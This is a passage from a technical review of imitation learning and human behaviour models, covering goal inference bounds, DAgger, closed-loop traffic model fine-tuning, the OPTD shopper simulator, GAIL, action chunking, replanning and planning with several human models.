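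In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ describes which end they prefer. The human model is exactly right unless θ is below 0.001. People with such a low θ are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from one tiny interval. If that interval is a trillionth of the range, they still pick from it only about 0.1% of the time, so the divergence between the person and the model is about 0.02 nats. But if the one recorded choice comes from that interval, it is overwhelming evidence that θ is close to 0. If the interval is near the top of the range, the model will instead imply a high θ.

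Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the recorded actions exactly. They also prove a more encouraging result, which assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c as θ changes. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less likely as θ increases, it can't become more likely again. Then

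average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence per step between the person and the human model, given the person's true goals. With unlimited data, the proof takes three steps:

- The inferred θ fits the recorded actions at least as well as the true θ does, because the AI chose it for its fit.
- It can't fit them better than the person's true probabilities do. Switching from the true θ to the inferred one therefore improves the log loss by at most D.
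- Because of the curvature, a distance r between the two values of θ changes the log loss by at least cr²/2. So cr²/2 is at most D.

The divergence D is an average over situations that the person reached, so distribution shift doesn't affect this result. This is one of the few cases where better one-step predictions guarantee better performance on the task the model is used for. However, the squared error shrinks in proportion to D, so halving the error requires a human model with a quarter of the divergence.

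Long tasks can still make the divergence larger. If the person misunderstands how their actions affect the world, Hong and colleagues' limit on D grows with the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the person looks. For the same misunderstanding, looking 100 steps ahead instead of 10 raises the limit a hundredfold.

Tests of the theory used small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated players were short-sighted, misjudged their control over the spacecraft or were still learning. In every case, when the divergence was small, so was the error in the inferred goals.

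In a test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the AI had to infer where the landing pad was. People often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-perfect play got the position wrong. The researchers then mixed this model with one cloned from the ten people's games. The inferred position became more accurate as the cloned model's share increased.

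This is weaker evidence about real people than it may seem. The researchers used the cloned model as the true human behaviour, so mixing in more of it was bound to bring the human model closer to the truth in every situation. Ordinarily, a model could become more accurate on average without improving in the situations that reveal what a person wants. The AI also had to infer only one number, whereas people's goals are usually much more complicated.

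Hong and colleagues know of simple navigation problems where the curvature assumption fails, and they warn that relying on the limit there could lead to catastrophically wrong conclusions without anyone noticing. The limit also applies only to the inferred goals, not to what an AI does with them. An AI that plans in a new environment may encounter situations where a small error in the goals makes a large difference, and they point out that no general limit on the resulting loss is possible without knowing that environment.

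## Which methods make whole paths more accurate?

The right method depends on why the paths go wrong. A model that predicts badly after its own mistakes needs training on the situations those mistakes lead to, and one that lacks memory needs more of the history as input. If a planner relies on the model, changing how the planner uses the predictions may be easier than improving them.

### Asking people what they would do in the model's situations

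DAgger deals with distribution shift most directly, by having the demonstrator say what to do in situations the model reached. Two recent robot studies suggest that the choice of situations matters more than the number of demonstrated actions. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot trained on 26,373 actions from a teacher's own paths succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. When it was trained on the same number of teacher actions, but covering situations the robot had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. More than quadrupling the number of actions from the teacher's own paths raised success to only 78.8%.

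In *DreamVLA* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot learned four tasks, such as opening a drawer. After training on 800 ordinary recordings, it failed at two of the tasks every time. When 600 of the 800 recordings came from DAgger instead, it succeeded at those two tasks 54% and 18% of the time, and its success rates on the other two rose by 6 and 12 percentage points.

DAgger doesn't always help. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a model annotating recordings of animals had 0% accuracy on two tasks both before and after DAgger. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to distribution shift. The model still never placed a marker after the extra training, so the situations it reached may also have given it too little to learn from.

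DAgger is harder to use when the teacher is a person rather than a program. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten people teach a robot to separate one object from a group. Each person taught it both by steering it and by correcting it, which meant watching its attempts and giving the action it should have taken at each moment. With 60 recordings, the robot succeeded 60% of the time when taught by steering and 40% when taught by correction. The corrections were often inconsistent, perhaps because people never saw what their suggested actions would have done.

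*HG-DAgger* (2018) avoids this problem by letting the person take control when the robot gets into trouble. But *Mulligan* (2026) points out that such a takeover can teach only recovery. *Mulligan* instead goes back to the start of the failed attempt and has the person do the whole task, which takes as long as making a new recording.

Corrections can't replace missing memory either. Zeng and colleagues added three rounds of corrections to their furniture task, with a demonstrator taking over from the robot. The robot learned to fix basic errors such as missed insertions, but it still lined up the table leg over and over without picking it up. The model's input was only two images, so it couldn't determine when to stop lining up the leg, even with corrections from a demonstrator who could remember earlier steps.

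Modelling ordinary people is harder than teaching a robot. A robot's teacher only has to know an action that works, but a shopper would have to say what they themselves would do on a page they would never have opened, after clicks they didn't make. They may not know, and they don't have to act on their answer. People who say they would buy the €60 kettle may not do so with their own money. Economists call this gap between stated and real choices hypothetical bias, and *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects many descriptions of it.

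A shop could instead hand a simulated shopper's half-finished session to a real person with a real budget. The budget would give the person a stake in the outcome, but they still wouldn't have formed the plan behind the earlier clicks.

A human model also needs more answers, because it has to learn how often people take each action. Estimating a 60/40 split to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 90 answers to the same situation. Pooling answers from similar situations can reduce that number, but we learn much less from one answer per situation about a population of shoppers than about a robot teacher that always does the same thing in a given situation.

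### Using the recorded path to correct a simulated driver

Developers can also train a model on its own runs without asking anyone new. The difficulty is finding the right answer in situations that no person was in. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, get it from the original recording. Their model controls all the road users in a scene by picking from 2,048 short movements, each lasting half a second. After ordinary behaviour cloning, training continues like this:

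1. Start the model in a recorded scene.
2. For each road user, find the 32 movements that the model considers most probable.
3. Carry out whichever of these brings the road user closest to where the real one went next.
4. From the resulting position, train the model to choose the movement, out of all 2,048, that would lead closest to the real road user's next position.
5. Repeat from the new position until the eight-second scene ends.

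The simulated car therefore drifts slightly off the recorded path, and the model learns to steer back. The researchers compared this with other kinds of further training on 880 scenes, using the Waymo challenge's realism score:

| Further training | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 |
| Sample from the 5 most probable movements | 0.6478 |
| The same, but drop runs that stray too far | 0.6860 |
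| Take the closest of the 5 most probable | 0.7423 |
| Take the closest of the 32 most probable | 0.7616 |

Training on freely sampled runs made the model much worse. Suppose the real car turned left at a junction but the simulated car goes straight. The recording no longer shows what a driver would do in the simulated car's position, but training still pushes the simulated car towards the road on the left. Choosing the movement closest to the recorded one prevents this by keeping the simulated car near the real one.

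On the public leaderboard, the method raised the score of a model with 7 million parameters from 0.7591 to 0.7702, above the 0.7614 of a model from the same family with 102 million. Part of that gain came from a better set of movements and other settings. When the researchers tuned the original model as well as they could, it reached 0.7671, so the new training probably added about 0.003. The gain was clearer for a planner that drove a single car. Its collision rate fell from 5.7% to 4.2%, and the rate at which it left the road fell from 0.53% to 0.35%.

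The extra training took about 26 hours on eight powerful graphics processors, on top of 54 hours of cloning. It needs no new human data, although *ForSim* (2026) criticises the method for depending on scarce demonstrations. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that the training runs stay tied to the recordings and so still differ from real free runs. The method also assumes that a driver who has drifted would return to exactly the original path. That's reasonable for a drift of half a metre, but a shopper who opens the wrong kettle may well like it and not go back to the original one.

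### Training on a simulated shopper's own responses

The shopping simulator OPTD (on-policy trajectory distillation) also trains on its own output, and it had the best free-run scores in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In OPTD, both start as copies of a model already trained on recorded sessions.

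Before this training, a much larger language model reads each complete session and writes a summary of what the shopper seemed to want, such as which features they were comparing. The summary leaves out specific products, actions and outcomes, so it can't simply give away the answers. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a real situation from the recordings.
2. Have the student write a response, consisting of a short reason and an action.
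3. Have the teacher, which also sees the summary, give its probabilities for every word (or part of a word) at each position in the student's response.
4. Adjust the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

A limit stops the teacher from relying too much on the summary, which the student never sees. If q₀ is the teacher's prediction without the summary and q₁ its prediction with it, the student's target is

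q(v) ∝ q₀(v)^(1−λ) × q₁(v)^λ

for each possible word v. At every position, training uses the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the divergence D(q‖q₀) at or below 0.02. Suppose a single word decides whether the shopper goes back to the list. If the teacher gives "back" 60% without the summary and 90% with it, the target is only about 70%. Another part of the training keeps the student close to the recorded responses.

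Each training sample is a single response in a situation taken from recordings of real shoppers, so the student never trains on the pages its own mistakes would lead to. Training the student on its own output can prevent errors from building up within a response, for example when a badly worded reason leads to a bad action, but it doesn't directly teach the student to recover from a wrong click.

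The summary also can't give the student any information about the shopper that isn't already in the session so far. It probably helps by making the training signal less noisy, because a recorded action is only one sample of what the shopper might have done, while the teacher rates all the alternatives.

Zhao and colleagues tested five versions of OPTD, each with one change. They replaced the student's own responses with recorded ones, removed the summary, removed the limit, removed the training on recorded responses, or skipped the initial training on recorded sessions. Each change worsened at least one of four selected scores, and skipping the initial training had the worst effect. OPTD therefore relies heavily on ordinary behaviour cloning to perform well in free runs. It also needs many complete sessions and a large model to summarise them.

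### Rewarding runs that look human

Behaviour cloning judges each action by whether it matches the recording. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, also takes into account where the action leads. It trains two networks against each other:

1. The human model acts on its own in the environment.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the model's actions from people's. For each situation s and action a, it outputs a probability D(s, a) that they come from a person.
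3. The human model earns a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)) at each step, and reinforcement learning makes it favour actions that lead to a high total reward.
4. The process repeats, so the discriminator has to find subtler differences as the model improves.

With natural logarithms, the reward is 2.3 for a step that looks 90% likely to be human and 0.1 for one that looks 10% likely. If a simulated shopper types "kettlekettle" and then scrolls through an empty page, each scroll gets a low reward. Training therefore makes the typing error less likely, even if the error itself looks human enough.

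But a discriminator that receives only one step at a time can miss unrealistic paths, so it needs the history too. In the example with ten junctions, a model that turns at random takes each turning as often as people do, so no single step distinguishes it from a person, although people take almost none of its routes. The reward can also make sessions too long. Because it is never negative, a simulated shopper can accumulate more reward by not leaving, unless developers change the reward or fix the length of the run.

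According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, the first use of GAIL for highway driving produced more realistic lane-keeping and car-following than cloning did, particularly in longer runs. But Carroll and colleagues tried GAIL for their models of Overcooked players and chose cloning because it worked better in early experiments.

GAIL also requires many free runs in an environment, and its training is unstable, as *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes. Guo and colleagues found one cause of this instability in traffic with many simulated cars. Suppose one car drives normally while two others crash nearby. Recordings of people rarely contain such crashes, so the discriminator classifies the whole scene as unrealistic and gives the normal driver a low reward too. The problem gets worse in heavy traffic because there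 are more pairs of neighbouring cars that could behave strangely: 45 pairs for a car with 10 neighbours, and 435 for a car with 30.

Their discriminator instead scores how each car fits the road and, separately, how it interacts with each neighbour, leaving out how the neighbours interact with one another. They start from a cloned model to save computation, and add part of the neighbours' rewards to each car's own so that no car improves at the others' expense. Training became more stable, and the model achieved the best realism score at the time on the 2025 Waymo challenge.

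A more recent approach drops the discriminator and uses the challenge's realism score as the reward. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SMART-R1, and *RLFTSim* (2026) both do this. Reinforcement learning can then improve whole runs without anyone having to decide which single action was right. But a model could learn the unrealistic combinations of speed and distance that the score misses. *Flow-ERD* (2026) also warns that these methods don't explicitly preserve the variety of human behaviour. A model trained on a score needs a separate test of realism, ideally one that compares whole paths.

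### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot programs predict a series of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before observing the situation again. This often raises success rates a lot, but researchers disagree about why.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved that long enough chunks can prevent errors from growing exponentially in continuous movements. A model that reacts at every step may make a small deviation larger, but it can't do this within a chunk because it doesn't react until the chunk ends. The proof requires that deviations fade when nobody corrects them. Many robots meet this condition because a separate controller steers the arm to each commanded position. For systems that don't, such as a pole that falls over unless someone balances it, they recommend training on recordings made with small random disturbances.

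A common explanation is that chunks shorten the effective horizon. A program that carries out ten actions at a time makes only 20 decisions in a 200-step task, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested this explanation with a program that bases each action on an image from several steps earlier. The program still chooses a new action at every step, so its horizon is no shorter. They also tested a version that randomly picks how old an image to use at each step.

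| Task | Latest image, one action | Chunks | Older image, one action | Random delay, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household-style tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Fitting a square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, using an older image worked even better than using chunks, so the improvement can't require a shorter horizon. Lazzati and colleagues also proved that using older images has the same worst-case limit on error growth as using chunks, because the robot had made fewer errors when those images were taken.

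Old images also help to reproduce human timing. When people opened a drawer, they usually paused at the handle before pulling. The latest image looks the same throughout the pause, so a program given only this image can't determine how long the pause has lasted. An image from before the pause makes this easier to estimate. In the tool task, a fixed delay explained only part of the gain, while random delays worked almost as well as chunks. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a program trained on chunks learns several ways to predict the same action, and that combining them reduces its errors, as averaging several forecasts often does.

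Zeng and colleagues tested the explanation differently, by giving robots more memory. One physical robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, and another had to slide a slip of paper into a small bag. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts.

| Images in memory | Actions before looking again | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
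| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

The robots did better committing to eight actions when they had little memory, but reacting quickly when they had more. With so few attempts, the difference between 75% and 90% could be chance, but simulated tasks showed the same pattern. A history of twelve images worked less well than one of eight, probably because longer histories need more training data.

A shorter horizon may still matter when data are scarce. With 100 recordings of a demonstrator without memory, Zeng and colleagues' furniture program did best when it performed four actions before looking again. With 200 or more, it generally did best when it looked again after every action. Scarce data may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues, who had 50 recordings per Libero task, consider programs that use long histories ineffective in practice.

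These experiments measure success at a task, so they don't show that chunks make behaviour more human. For a model of shoppers, committing to five clicks in advance would be a poor fix, since the later clicks depend on pages the shopper hasn't seen. Giving the model more history seems better where there are enough recordings, provided that free runs show it isn't just copying its own last action.

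### Looking less far ahead and planning again

A planner can avoid some of the errors in long forecasts by predicting only a few steps, taking one action, observing what the person does, and planning again from there. At 95% accuracy per step with independent errors, a 5-step forecast is entirely right 77% of the time and a 20-step forecast 36%. The simulation lemma's bound on the error in a plan's predicted value grows faster with length. If the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in every situation and each step is worth at most 1, the bound is 0.1 for 5 steps and 1.9 for 20.

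This method needs no new training data, only a person to observe and enough computing power to plan repeatedly. Because it relies on observing someone, it can't help a shop forecast a whole session before the customer arrives or simulate an A/B test without customers.

It also can't undo early actions. Suppose the shop's program offers a 20% discount because the model predicts that the shopper will otherwise leave. If the shopper would have bought at full price, the program observes the purchase too late to withdraw the discount. A short forecast can make such mistakes more likely when the harm comes after the forecast ends. For example, a discount may raise sales within five steps but lead customers to wait for the next one. The planner can add an estimate of what happens afterwards, as the chess program Allie does when it estimates who will win from a position, but that estimate can also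 be wrong.

Replanning doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the person either. Carroll and colleagues tested a program that planned the best joint actions for two Overcooked players, then planned again after each step once it had observed its partner's move. It did well with a copy of itself, but its score dropped sharply with a model trained to imitate human players. In one of their examples, the best plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the AI serves the soup, but the person goes for a dish. A program that assumes perfect play keeps predicting that the person will turn round, even though each new plan starts from their true position.

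A planner should therefore also update its model of the person. For example, if someone takes route A four days in a row, the planner should predict route A on the fifth day.

### Planning with several human models

A planner that uses one human model tends to choose plans that exploit that model's errors. It can instead test each plan with several models, trained on different recordings or with different assumptions about people's habits. Suppose three models predict the following profits, in euros per customer:

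| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a large discount | 10 | 9 | −5 | 4.7 | −5 |
| Show a comparison | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |

A planner that maximises the average offers the discount, while a more cautious one that maximises the worst case shows the comparison. The cautious planner can reject a good plan that does badly under just one far-fetched model.

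Averaging works well if the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example with 100 plans, a planner using one poor model chose a plan worth 0.79 on average, when the best was worth 2.51. Averaging ten such models would raise the chosen plan's worth to about 1.82 if their errors were fully independent, but only to 1.03 if they shared half of their error variance. Models trained on the same recordings probably share many errors, especially about situations that none of the recordings contain. Using more models also takes more computation. Disagreement between the models is a useful sign that the planner should ask the person or choose a safer plan.

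The closest evidence comes from the two Overcooked studies, in which agents trained with more varied partners cooperated best with real people. Those partners were artificial players rather than models fitted to people, and the agents used reinforcement learning rather than comparing plans. Adding partners also isn't enough if they all miss the same behaviour.

### Which methods have researchers tested with people?

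Training with varied partners has the strongest test of this kind, because people played with the agents. The results are evidence about how well the agents cooperate with people, but they don't show how accurately any model predicts people's actions.

OPTD was tested indirectly, by comparison with a single A/B test on one platform. The traffic methods can be compared only with recordings of real drivers, over eight seconds, and nobody in those recordings was responding to a simulated car.

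In many of the robot studies, people supplied corrections or recordings, but the researchers then measured whether the robot succeeded. Carroll and colleagues tested their replanning programs only with cloned players. Their trained agents played with real people and could react to every move. The self-play agents they beat could also react to every move, so the comparison can't show how much reacting helped.
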